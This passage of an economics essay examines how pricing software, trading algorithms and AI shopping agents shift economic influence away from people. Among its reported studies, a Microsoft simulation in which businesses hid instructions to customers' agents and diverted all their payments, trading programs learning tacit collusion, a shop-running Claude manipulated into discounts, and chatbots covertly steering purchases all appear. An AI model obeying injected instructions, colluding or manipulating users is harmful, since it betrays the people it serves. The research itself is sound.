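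Pricing software benefits buyers only as far as competition forces sellers to use it that way. A petrol station that reacts faster to a fall in the price of oil can pass on the saving sooner, but it has little reason to if all its neighbours can match its price cut just as fast. Personalised pricing has the most mixed effects, since it can make a product affordable to people who couldn't pay a uniform price while charging more to those who could.

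The claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people have delegated only a little choice to algorithms is therefore weaker for sellers than for shoppers. Calvano and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Shoppers delegated no decisions in the process, but the German results suggest that they can still lose some influence, because a threat to buy elsewhere puts less pressure on a shop when the one next door uses similar software.

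## How trading algorithms affect where capital goes

Software also trades the shares and bonds of the companies that own the shops and petrol stations. The prices of those shares and bonds affect which companies can afford to expand, so a saver can influence what the economy makes years from now, much as a shopper influences what it makes today.

### From a saver to a wind farm

Suppose a company could spend £100 million on a wind farm that would earn £8 million a year indefinitely. The money has to come from savers who could spend it now or invest it elsewhere. If they want 3% a year for waiting and another 4% for the risk that the wind farm earns less than expected, the company's *cost of capital* is 7%. At that rate the income is worth £8 million ÷ 0.07, or about £114 million, and the wind farm is worth building. If savers grow more nervous and want 6% for the risk, the cost of capital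 rises to 9%, the income is worth only about £89 million, and the company should drop the plan.

Savers express these preferences by buying and selling. When they get nervous, they sell shares, the price falls, and a company that issues new shares has to give up more of its future profits to raise the same £100 million.

Savers' moral views can work in the same way. If many savers refuse to own coal companies, other investors have to hold more coal shares, and will do so only at a lower price. This discount resembles the premium that a cigarette factory pays its workers, but it is probably small while plenty of investors don't object. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that such boycotts, on their recent scale, change the cost of capital too little to affect what companies build. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk did find in 2009 that alcohol, tobacco and gambling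 shares had earned higher returns than comparable shares, though later researchers attributed much of the difference to other features of those companies.

Savers influence where capital goes in proportion to what they have invested, and the richest 10% of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold. Many other savers have never picked an investment, because their employer put their pension contributions into a default fund.

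### When share prices affect companies

When one saver sells a share to another, the company receives nothing. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) points out that the stock market provides a company with capital only when it issues shares. Large American companies seldom need to do this. In most recent years, they have together spent more buying back shares than they raised by issuing new ones. They pay for much of their investment out of profits, as the biggest technology companies did for most of their early spending on AI data centres. Managers decide how to use those profits, and savers influence those decisions mainly through what managers think shareholders will tolerate.

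Bond and colleagues argue that share prices still affect these decisions, because prices contain information. If a manager announces a takeover and her company's share price falls, she may cancel the deal because she concludes that investors have noticed a problem. Her pay may also depend on the share price, which gives her a reason to try to raise it.

Share prices also influence who controls a company. Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets: The Impact of Prices on Takeovers*, estimated that a fall in a company's valuation from the upper to the lower quartile raised the chance of a takeover by seven percentage points, when the average chance was 6%. They based this on price falls that occurred because mutual funds had to sell shares to repay savers who withdrew their money. A company could therefore become a takeover target because savers withdrew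 money for reasons unrelated to it.

Prices may matter less than this suggests. In 1990 Randall Morck, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that share prices explained little about companies' investment once they accounted for sales and cash flow, and concluded that the stock market might be something of a sideshow. Bond and colleagues reply that a manager who usually learns nothing from the price may still avoid a disastrous project on the one occasion when she does. I find this a persuasive defence of the theory, but it also makes the effect hard to measure.

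Even an accurate share price may not help a manager decide what to build. Suppose traders are sure that the company will never build the wind farm. The share price correctly leaves it out, so the manager can't use the price to judge whether the wind farm would make money. Bond and colleagues call a price's accuracy about a company's future value *forecasting price efficiency*, and its usefulness to people making decisions *revelatory price efficiency*. A program that trades on predictions of share prices earns money from forecasting, whether or not its trades give managers useful information.

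### What trading software decides

Trading algorithms do very different jobs, and most of them don't judge companies at all.

| Type | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Execution algorithm | Splits a large order into small ones and times them | What to buy or sell, how much, and any price limit |
| Market making | Offers to buy and sell all day, adjusting its prices constantly | Which markets to trade in and how much risk to take |
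| High-frequency arbitrage | Trades when related prices are briefly out of line | Which relationships to exploit and how much to spend on speed |
| Index fund | Buys whatever matches a published index | The rules of the index, and whether to invest in the fund |
| AI-based stock selection | Picks shares and decides how much of each to hold | The objective, the data, the risk limits and when to switch it off |

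No single figure covers all algorithmic trading. Industry estimates usually attribute about half of American share trading to high-frequency firms. The total would be much higher if it included every order that software splits up for a human fund manager. The research firm Tabb Group estimated that hedge funds that rely on algorithms accounted for about 27% of share trading in 2017, a figure Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) cite in a presentation.

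The size of passive investing also depends on the definition. Index funds hold just over half of the money in American mutual funds and exchange-traded funds, but less than a fifth of the American stock market, because many investors own shares in other ways. Alex Chinco and Marco Sammon measured how much trading occurs when an index changes its members, which also captures pension funds and other investors that track an index without using an index fund. They estimated that passive investors owned at least a third of the market in 2021.

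An index fund typically holds companies in proportion to their market value, so it relies on other traders to work out what each company is worth. People who invest in the fund therefore leave that judgement to people and programs they know nothing about.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an American mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. It used an execution algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied what happened next using records of every trade in those futures contracts.

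This rule assumes that heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next, and if volume doubles, it sells 3,600. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program has no way to separate those trades from the rest.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders bought some of them but together never held more than about 4,000, and shortly before the low point they quickly sold about 2,000. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. In the shares and funds linked to the index, more than 20,000 trades still went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to normal by 3.08 p.m., 36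 minutes after the selling began.

Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded the most while holding few contracts at any time. These accounts did 34% of the trading in the three days before the crash and 29% on the day itself. In a 2014 version of the study, the researchers concluded that the high-frequency traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants.

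A person decided to sell, chose the amount and set no price limit, so the crash is an example of software following a poor instruction literally. Some investors lost a lot of money, but a fall that lasts half an hour is unlikely to change anyone's plans to build a factory.

### Races that last millionths of a second

High-frequency arbitrage imposes a smaller, daily cost on investors. If the price of an American index jumps, offers to sell related shares in London are briefly too cheap. Fast traders rush to accept those offers while the sellers rush to cancel them.

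Ordinary market data leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order changes nothing. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained all the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including those that arrived too late. They found an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up 22% of trading volume in those companies, and six firms won 82% of the races.

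The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races were worth around $5 billion a year in total across the world's stock markets. Traders who risk losing these races charge everyone a little more to trade. Without the races, the cost of trading would fall by 17%. Exchanges could end them by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and matching them all at once, so that being a few microseconds faster would no longer help.

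The races waste talent and equipment but barely affect where capital goes. They cost investors about 0.005% of the value of what they trade. If every share in the wind farm company changed hands once a year, and savers demanded that much extra return to compensate, the cost of capital would rise from 7% to 7.005%. This would reduce the value of the wind farm's income by about £80,000, out of £114 million.

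### Programs that learn to hold back

Software could have a larger effect on where capital goes if it kept information out of prices. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which programs know an asset's true value and learn how much to trade through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in the experiments on retail prices. The more the programs buy, the closer the price gets to the true value, and the less they earn on each share.

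Suppose a share normally trades at £10, two programs have information showing that it is worth £22, and every thousand shares they buy raises the price by £1.

| | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 4,000 | £18 | £16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | £16 | £18,000 |
| Only one holds back | 4,500 and 3,000 | £17.50 | £20,250 and £13,500 |

Both programs earn more if both hold back, but each can gain by buying more while the other doesn't. In the simulations, the programs learned to hold back when there was little random trading by others. If the price moved so much that somebody had probably traded heavily, they traded heavily themselves for a round or two, which made cheating unprofitable. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, roughly three-quarters of the possible gain from acting as a single trader. When the programs couldn't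 see the previous round's price, the extra profit disappeared.

When there was more random trading, the programs held back for a simpler reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program that traded heavily and made a big loss through bad luck stopped trading heavily, so it never learned that heavy trading did better on average. After a lucky gain, it repeated the trade until it learned the true average. All the programs ended up too cautious, and each profited from the others' caution.

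Either way, the price reflected less of the programs' information. In the example, the price rises only halfway to the share's true value when the programs hold back, instead of two-thirds of the way when they compete. A manager who relied on the price would be more likely to turn down a good project.

It is uncertain whether this happens in real markets. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during New York trading hours, that would take about 3 to 8,500 years. Firms can train their programs in simulated markets, and Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often do, but a program trained against simulated rivals may not learn to cooperate with real ones. The extra profits also shrank as the number of informed traders grew.

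Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, especially for programs that are merely too cautious, but using a different word doesn't make the price any less wrong. Market-making programs may have a similar problem. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites simulations by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned to keep a wider gap between their buying and selling prices than competition would allow.

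### What regulators have found

Regulators have so far mostly published warnings and advice, not measurements of harm. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI models could lead firms to take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also worried that a model might learn that crises increase its profits and act to make one more likely. In a late-2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, financial firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous decision-making, though the survey covered much more than trading.

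In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, examined how those authorities could monitor the adoption of AI. It had already identified similar behaviour across markets as a risk, and according to A-Team Insight, it plans to look more closely at algorithmic trading. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the voluntary tools for supervising AI, including AI agents, that the International Organisation of Securities Commissions issued in May 2026. The FSB followed in June with a consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), and expects to publish the final version later this year.

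### Whose signals move prices

On one view, trading algorithms carry out people's instructions faster and more cheaply. This describes execution and market making well. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading has become cheaper overall since computers replaced people on trading floors, so savers keep more of their returns.

The other view is that algorithms make prices respond more to signals no saver chose. This is more plausible for AI that selects shares. Suppose a fund's customers are saving for retirement in 30 years, and its program learns that shares in companies people talk about online tend to rise for a week. The program buys those shares, and the companies' cost of capital falls a little because they are popular online.

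But human fund managers have always chased such signals. In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will find prettiest. Software makes things worse only if it follows irrelevant signals more often than people do, or if many programs follow the same ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains why the second is a concern. Prices can be sensible even when individual traders make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. Programs that share a model or learn from similar data may all make the same mistake.

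The evidence favours the first view for most trading today, because the algorithms that trade the most have little effect, beyond a few minutes, on which companies look attractive. That could change if AI stock selection grows. For now, managers' discretion over profits probably does more than trading software to separate investment from savers' wishes. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people have delegated little to algorithms. That claim is therefore wrong about when to trade, but much closer to the truth about what to build.

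### Who votes with an index fund's shares

Shareholders can also influence companies directly by voting on directors and proposals. But when someone saves through an index fund, the fund owns the shares and its manager normally casts the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at the average S&P 500 company. A small team at each firm controls those votes, although the savers receive the dividends and bear the losses.

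This matters most to savers who care about how companies behave. If refusing to own coal shares hardly changes coal companies' cost of capital, savers may achieve more by voting for different directors, but those who invest through an index fund have given up their votes.

Some fund managers offer *pass-through voting*, which lets investors influence how the fund votes its shares. BlackRock introduced it for institutional clients in 2022, and Vanguard began testing it with individual investors in 2023. Investors usually choose from a short list of policies, such as following the company board's recommendations or giving more weight to environmental and social issues. About 40,000 people took part in Vanguard's 2024 trial, a small fraction of those eligible. If a fund owns 10% of a company, and customers with 2% of the fund's money choose a policy, they control 0.2% of the company's votes.

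Few people want to study proposals from hundreds of companies, and even professionals are handing some of this work to software. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that JPMorgan's asset management business would stop using outside voting advisers in the US and rely partly on its own AI system to analyse proposals. Similar software could ask an ordinary saver a few dozen questions about her views and then vote her share of the fund at every meeting. Fund managers would have to allow this, and she would have to trust the software to apply her answers to proposals she had never seen.

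## What happens when software does the buying

A *purchasing agent* is an AI system that chooses goods on a person's instructions and may also pay for them. Someone who tells one to buy her a kettle has to trust it, much as a saver would have to trust software that voted her shares. By the 2026 holiday season, several of these agents could place orders as well as suggest products, and shops and payment companies had begun to count what they bought.

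### From search to standing authority

A shopper can hand buying over to software one step at a time. She might ask a chatbot what kinds of kettle exist, have it cut the list to three, let it pick one, or let it pay. She could also let it buy whatever the household needs without asking her each time. Most of the figures in the table come from a survey by the software company Salesforce of more than 2,500 people in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Salesforce* (2026), in Greek, and IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026), in Spanish, are news reports that cover the survey in detail.

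| Step | What the shopper still decides | How far it had gone by the 2026 holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Which products to consider | Almost 20% start their holiday shopping with an AI tool |
| Shortlist | Which of a few products to buy | 31% have tried a personal agent, mainly for comparing products and finding gift ideas |
| Choice | Whether to accept the suggestion | 74% trust AI recommendations, and 11% would drop a purchase if an assistant advised against it |
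| Payment | What to ask for | 8% have let AI buy something for them |
| Standing authority | When to withdraw it | About 3% give a personal agent unlimited access to their financial details |

The figures for choice are the weakest evidence, since someone can trust a recommendation and still ignore it. The 3% is 9% of the 31% who have tried a personal agent, and unlimited access doesn't mean the agent buys things unprompted. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Among people with a personal agent, 36% say they have set up a separate credit card for it, but only 19% say they have used the agent at the payment stage.

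In other surveys, too, most people stop short of letting an agent pay. Klaviyo, a marketing software company, found that only 6% of consumers were comfortable using an agent to complete a purchase, according to Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026). Riskified, a fraud-prevention company, found that 16% were comfortable with an agent spending their money autonomously, according to The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*. All these companies sell software to online shops, so they have little reason to understate interest in agents.

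### Why "influenced" is so much larger than "bought"

Salesforce's best-known figures suggest far more delegation. It forecast that AI would influence 21% of online sales worldwide, or $75.8 billion, in the week ending on Cyber Monday. In later Salesforce data, AI influenced 23% of holiday orders, according to Sostav's Russian report *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей*. But according to the Turkish site Coin-Turk, Accertify, another fraud-prevention company, found that agents made well under 1% of purchases, although they placed orders at 55% of the retailers it examined.

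The companies count different things. Salesforce's *AI and Agents Propel Cyber Week to Record $336.6B in Global Spend* (2025), the original release for the previous year, says that AI influenced 20% of purchases through "personalized product recommendations and conversational customer service". That seems to include purchases by shoppers who click on a suggested product, a feature online shops have had since the 1990s, and presumably by those who ask a shop's chatbot about returns before ordering. Salesforce also uses assumptions about the market to extrapolate from its own data to the whole retail industry. TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside evidence for the 20% figure.

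Some of the orders that AI influenced might have happened anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts estimated that three-quarters of the visits from Amazon's recommendations would have. If the same share applied to the 21% of orders that AI influenced, AI would have caused about 5% of all orders.

The 8% and Accertify's figure also differ because the first is a share of shoppers and the second is a share of purchases. Suppose 100 people each place 20 online orders over the season, and eight of them each let an agent place one order. Then 8% of shoppers have let an agent buy, but agents placed only 8 of the 2,000 orders, or 0.4%. If recommendations or a chatbot played some part in 420 of the orders, AI also influenced 21% of all orders.

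Purchases by agents are growing quickly from almost nothing. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, counted 115 times as many agent orders between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as a year earlier. If agents had placed 4 in every 100,000 orders in 2025, an increase of that size would raise their share to 0.46%. Stripe, a payments company, reported that spending by agents through its Link wallet was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before. Adobe reported that all American online retail spending rose by 245% between the same two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion. If Link is typical, agents' share of spending was more than 40% lower on Black Friday than a week earlier.

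Companies also report that people who use AI spend more. Walmart's chief executive said that customers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent 40% more per order, and Amazon's gave a figure of 50% for Alexa users, according to The Straits Times' *Necessities join gifts in US Black Friday shopping carts* (2026). Much of this could be because people have more questions when they buy something expensive, such as a television, than when they buy toothpaste. Differences between shoppers could also help explain Adobe's finding that visitors from AI tools were 72% more likely to buy on Cyber Monday. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) adds that Adobe did not disclose what share of visits or revenue came from AI.

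### When every agent picks the same kettle

In economics, a *principal–agent problem* arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows different things or has different aims. Shopping makes this harder because people give such short instructions. "Buy me a good kettle for under £40" leaves the agent to work out how noisy the kettle can be, how long it should last and whether the shopper objects to the company that makes it.

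Suppose ten people give that instruction. Six prefer kettle A, which boils quickly, and four prefer kettle B, which is quiet. If they shopped for themselves, six would buy A and four would buy B. If every agent picks A, four people get the kettle they like less and B loses all its sales. B's maker may then stop producing it, and anyone who studies the sales records will conclude that nobody wanted a quiet kettle.

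This can happen even if every agent is completely loyal. With no other information, A is the best guess for each shopper, because there is a 60% chance that she prefers it. Now suppose the agent has a hint about each person, perhaps from her past purchases, that points to the right kettle with probability *a*. When the hint points to B, the chance that she really prefers B is

0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*)).

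This is more than one half only if *a* is greater than 0.6. If the hint is weaker than that, the agent should ignore it and buy A for everyone. If the hint is right 80% of the time, the agent should follow it. On average, eight of the ten people will then get the kettle they want, and B will sell 4.4 kettles instead of none. The agent could also ask her whether she minds the noise, but each question takes up some of the time she hoped to save.

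Agents are also less varied than shoppers. Meta's personal agent, Muse, placed 53% of the agent orders Forter recorded, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). An unusual tendency in Muse could therefore affect about half of these orders at once, whereas one shopper's unusual taste in kettles hardly affects a manufacturer.

### Experiments with shopping agents

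In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and four co-authors tested what AI agents choose. They built a mock shopping site and had AI models from several companies look at a page of products and buy one. To find out what affected the choice, they randomly changed each product's position, price, rating and number of reviews, and added labels such as "sponsored".

The models generally responded to prices and ratings in the same direction as people do, but some responded much more strongly than others. They were less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose ones that the site endorsed. All of them favoured the top row, but different models favoured different columns. People also favour the top of a page, partly to save the effort of reading the rest. This bias is harder to justify in software that has the whole page available, since a product's position on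 the page is not a reason for a shopper to want it.

In some product categories, most of a model's purchases went to a few products, much as in the kettle example, and these products could differ between models. Allouah and colleagues also had an AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to agents. Some products gained a substantial share of sales, although only their descriptions had changed.

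Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI agents acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that served certain dishes, message several restaurants' agents and then pay one of them. The researchers specified what each customer wanted and what it was worth to her, so they could calculate how well her agent did.

The best models came close to the ideal result when a perfect search tool showed them only suitable businesses. They did worse with realistic search, and more search results tended to make their choices worse. Agents usually took the first offer they received, so replying faster gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality.

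The researchers also let businesses cheat, for instance by inventing awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but some of them led GPT-4o and several smaller models to send all their payments to the cheating businesses. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be harder to fool, though businesses will also be able to use them to cheat.

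### Agents that bargain

When AI agents bargain for people, the deals can vary more than when people bargain for themselves, even if every agent uses the same model. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found this in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), where people wrote instructions for AI agents that then negotiated with each other as buyers and sellers. The results were also related to the personal characteristics of whoever wrote the instructions, although nobody told the agents about these. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well *machine fluency*. A shy person no longer has to haggle face to face, but someone who writes poor instructions may get a worse deal in every negotiation her agent conducts.

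The choice of model can matter too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had Claude buy and sell their belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted, then bargained without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, some people were represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and others by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus improved the price by $2 to $3 an item, whether buying or selling, which is more than a tenth of the average price. People with Haiku rated their deals as about equally fair, so they apparently didn't notice the disadvantage.

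The participants were colleagues trading small things, so the results may not apply to strangers buying cars. But if richer people use better agents, they will get more for each dollar as well as having more dollars to spend. Differences in spending would then understate how unequally production responds to people's preferences.

AI sellers can also be too generous. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. The shop lost money, but a later trial with newer models and tighter procedures did much better. Customers probably won't keep this advantage, because a company that loses money this way will soon fix the problem.

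### Advice from a machine that is selling something

The Paypers distinguishes between agents that work for a shop, such as Walmart's Sparky, and agents that compare shops for a customer. The first kind resembles a shop assistant, and most people know that a shop assistant wants to sell them something. It is less obvious whom the second kind works for if sellers help pay for it.

Suppose kettles A and B both cost £30, and a shopper values A at £35 and B at £38, so she would be £3 better off with B. If A's maker pays the owner of her shopping assistant a £4 commission on each sale, the owner earns more by recommending A. The shopper can't outbid A's maker, because honest advice is worth only £3 to her. B's maker could offer a commission too, but then the recommendation goes to whichever maker has the larger profit margin to share.

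Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro measured how well a chatbot can steer people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). About 2,000 participants used either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. With the search page, 22% of participants chose a promoted book, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that tried to persuade them, 61% did. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and labelling the books as sponsored made no clear difference.

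The participants had little to lose by taking a different book, and they would probably resist more if they were choosing a car. Even so, this effect is far larger than any Shapiro and his co-authors found for television adverts. It gives some support to Galbraith's claim that sellers can create the demand they serve.

OpenAI started testing adverts with some American ChatGPT users in early 2026. It labels the adverts, keeps them separate from the answers and promises that they don't influence what ChatGPT recommends. A user can't easily check such a promise, because she sees only her own conversation, not what the chatbot would have recommended without the advertiser.

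### Whether a shopper's agent may enter the shop

An agent can compare shops only if the shops let it in. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser could log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon complained that Comet was disguised as an ordinary browser and kept operating after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Perplexity argued that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, but an appeals court soon suspended the order.

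Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer human visitors to software agents. It earns more than $50 billion a year from advertising, much of it from sellers who pay for a prominent place in its search results. If agents avoid sponsored products, as they did in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, those places are worth less.

Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* describes the quite different positions sellers had taken on AI agents by December 2026. Amazon had blocked Meta's Muse, though it was reportedly reconsidering, and United Airlines had barred other companies' agents from booking flights. Walmart planned to admit Muse under Walmart's terms. Target, which was preparing a partnership with Google's Gemini, changed its conditions so that anything an agent buys counts as authorised by the shopper. The shopper therefore pays for the agent's mistakes, though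 the agent's maker is better able to prevent them.

Shops also have honest reasons to be careful. Riskified, which sells fraud-detection systems, tested a feature that let people buy products inside ChatGPT. It found that 34% of the data that fraud-detection models normally use was missing, and some orders went through that a good system would have declined. Riskified has a commercial interest in this finding, but the problem is plausible because an agent doesn't type or browse like the person it is buying for.

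If agents need a shop's permission to enter, their makers have a reason to please the shop as well as the shopper. If an agent constantly sends Walmart's customers to a cheaper rival, Walmart may offer its maker worse terms next time.

### Asking a chatbot what to care about

Loyal agents still need information about what the shopper wants, and some people now also ask a chatbot what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic at the time, and the other two co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment".

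AI models rated the conversations on a four-step scale, from "none" to "severe", for the risk that users would adopt value judgements that weren't really their own. In a moderate case, a user regularly asks Claude to decide what is right or wrong, or whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude.

Anthropic's summary puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate ones at 1 in 210 and mild ones at 1 in 70, or about 2% in total. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, where 2% would be two million. The researchers also rated the risk of false beliefs and of actions that conflict with the user's values. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three problems, compared with about 1% in business and finance.

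These are risks, not confirmed harms. In the main sample, the researchers detected no cases of someone adopting a value judgement that wasn't her own, but they could detect this only if she expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation. The ratings are also rougher than they may sound. The model's ratings were within one step of people's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four steps, so a model that always answered "mild" would miss by more than one step only on severe cases.

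Users nearly always asked for these judgements themselves, and they rarely disagreed with the answer. In separate feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval is another proxy objective, and a company that trained its chatbot to maximise approval might make it too willing to tell people what to think.

People have always asked friends and priests what to do, and taking advice isn't the same as giving up one's judgement. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to care about coffee pickers, then has it choose her coffee, has delegated some of her judgement about what matters as well as the shopping. A farmer would learn at least as much about the chatbot from her purchase as about her.

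### How agents could strengthen consumers

Peyman Shahidi and four co-authors make the case for agents in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). The title refers to Ronald Coase's point that using a market takes time and money. Shoppers have to find products, compare them and sometimes haggle. They often accept a poor deal because finding a better one isn't worth the trouble. Agents could do this work very cheaply.

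Suppose shops charge anything from £40 to £60 for the same kettle, with every price in between equally likely. A shopper who checks *n* shops can expect the lowest price to be 40 + 20/(*n* + 1). If checking a shop takes £1.50 worth of her time, she should check three. She then pays £45 on average and uses £4.50 worth of time, for a total of £49.50. If a software agent can check a shop for 1p, it should check 44, and the total falls to about £40.90. She may gain more later, because shops that charge £60 will lose nearly all their customers unless they cut their prices.

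Agents can also read the small print and cancel subscriptions that people never get round to cancelling. They may help less familiar companies too. In Salesforce's survey, 30% of people who shop with AI said it often suggested brands they didn't know, which is some evidence against the fear that all agents will choose the same products.

These gains depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that takes the first offer, as most did in Microsoft's simulation, would pay £50 on average for the kettle, slightly more than the shopper's total cost of buying it herself. Shahidi and colleagues also expect sellers to respond, for example by making prices harder to compare. And if sending an enquiry takes almost no effort, sellers may receive more enquiries than they can answer.

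The gains also depend on who pays the agent. British financial advisers used to earn commission from the companies whose investments they recommended. In 2013 the regulator banned this for new advice, so advisers had to charge their clients, and many people with small savings now go without advice. Banning commission for purchasing agents would remove one reason for them to recommend the wrong product, but it might also leave people who can't pay for an agent without a good one.

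## Who could spend if machines did most work

A purchasing agent can spend only what its user has, and most people's money comes from work. If machines did nearly all the work, people who own little would have little to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. How much influence these people kept would depend on how far labour's share of income fell and on who owned the machines.

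### What workers earn now

The labour share in American business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It was in the low or mid-60s for most of the second half of the twentieth century, and Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* gives 63.9% for early 2000.

Recent changes in the labor share are small and uncertain. It fell by 1.6%, or just under one percentage point, over the year to the third quarter, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). In September, BLS (2026) put the second-quarter share at 52.8%. It must have revised that figure upwards since, because otherwise 53.0% would not be a record low.

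Hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose 2.1%. The longer decline in workers' share of income began well before AI could do much work. GDN Online names weaker unions and globalisation among its causes.

The 53% figure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP, though news reports often call it the workers' share of GDP, as Fortune (2026) did in January. It leaves out the government, where most of the value added is staff pay, and owner-occupied housing, where nobody earns a wage. Such differences in scope probably explain part of the gap between this figure and the roughly 60% that Kulveit and his co-authors use.

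Economists also disagree about what counts as labour income. A self-employed plumber earns money partly from her work and partly from her van and tools, and nobody records the split. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that an hour of her work is worth what an employee earns in an hour. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin estimated in 2013 that about a third of the decline in labour's share of income up to then came from the way statisticians estimate the pay of the self-employed.

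The measured labour share also depends on how software is counted. Suppose a firm sells $1,000 of goods and pays its workers $600, including $100 to programmers who write software for the firm's own use. Older accounts treated the software as a cost of making the goods, so output was $1,000 and the labour share was 60%. Modern accounts treat it as an investment, which raises output to $1,100 and lowers the labour share to 54.5%, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng found in 2020 that treating software, research and similar spending as investment explained the whole decline in the labour share in their data.

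### What workers would have left

Let *L* be the labour share and *k* the fraction of capital that workers own. Workers receive *L* as wages and a fraction *k* of the remaining 1 − *L* as dividends, interest and rent, so

workers' share of income = *L* + (1 − *L*)*k*.

If *k* is 0.1 and *L* is 0.6, workers receive 64% of income. If *L* falls to 0.1, they receive 19%. As *L* approaches zero, their share approaches *k*, so in a fully automated economy people would have only what they owned and what others gave them.

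Now suppose the government taxes other owners' capital income at a rate *t* and pays the money to workers. Their share becomes

*L* + (1 − *L*)[*k* + *t*(1 − *k*)].

When *L* is 0.1, other owners receive 81% of income before the tax. A 30% tax takes 24.3 percentage points of national income from them and raises the workers' share to about 43%.

The formula treats workers and other owners as separate groups and leaves out existing taxes and benefits. It also assumes that the tax doesn't reduce capital income or drive it abroad, and that *k* stays constant as wages fall, although people who lose their jobs often sell what they own.

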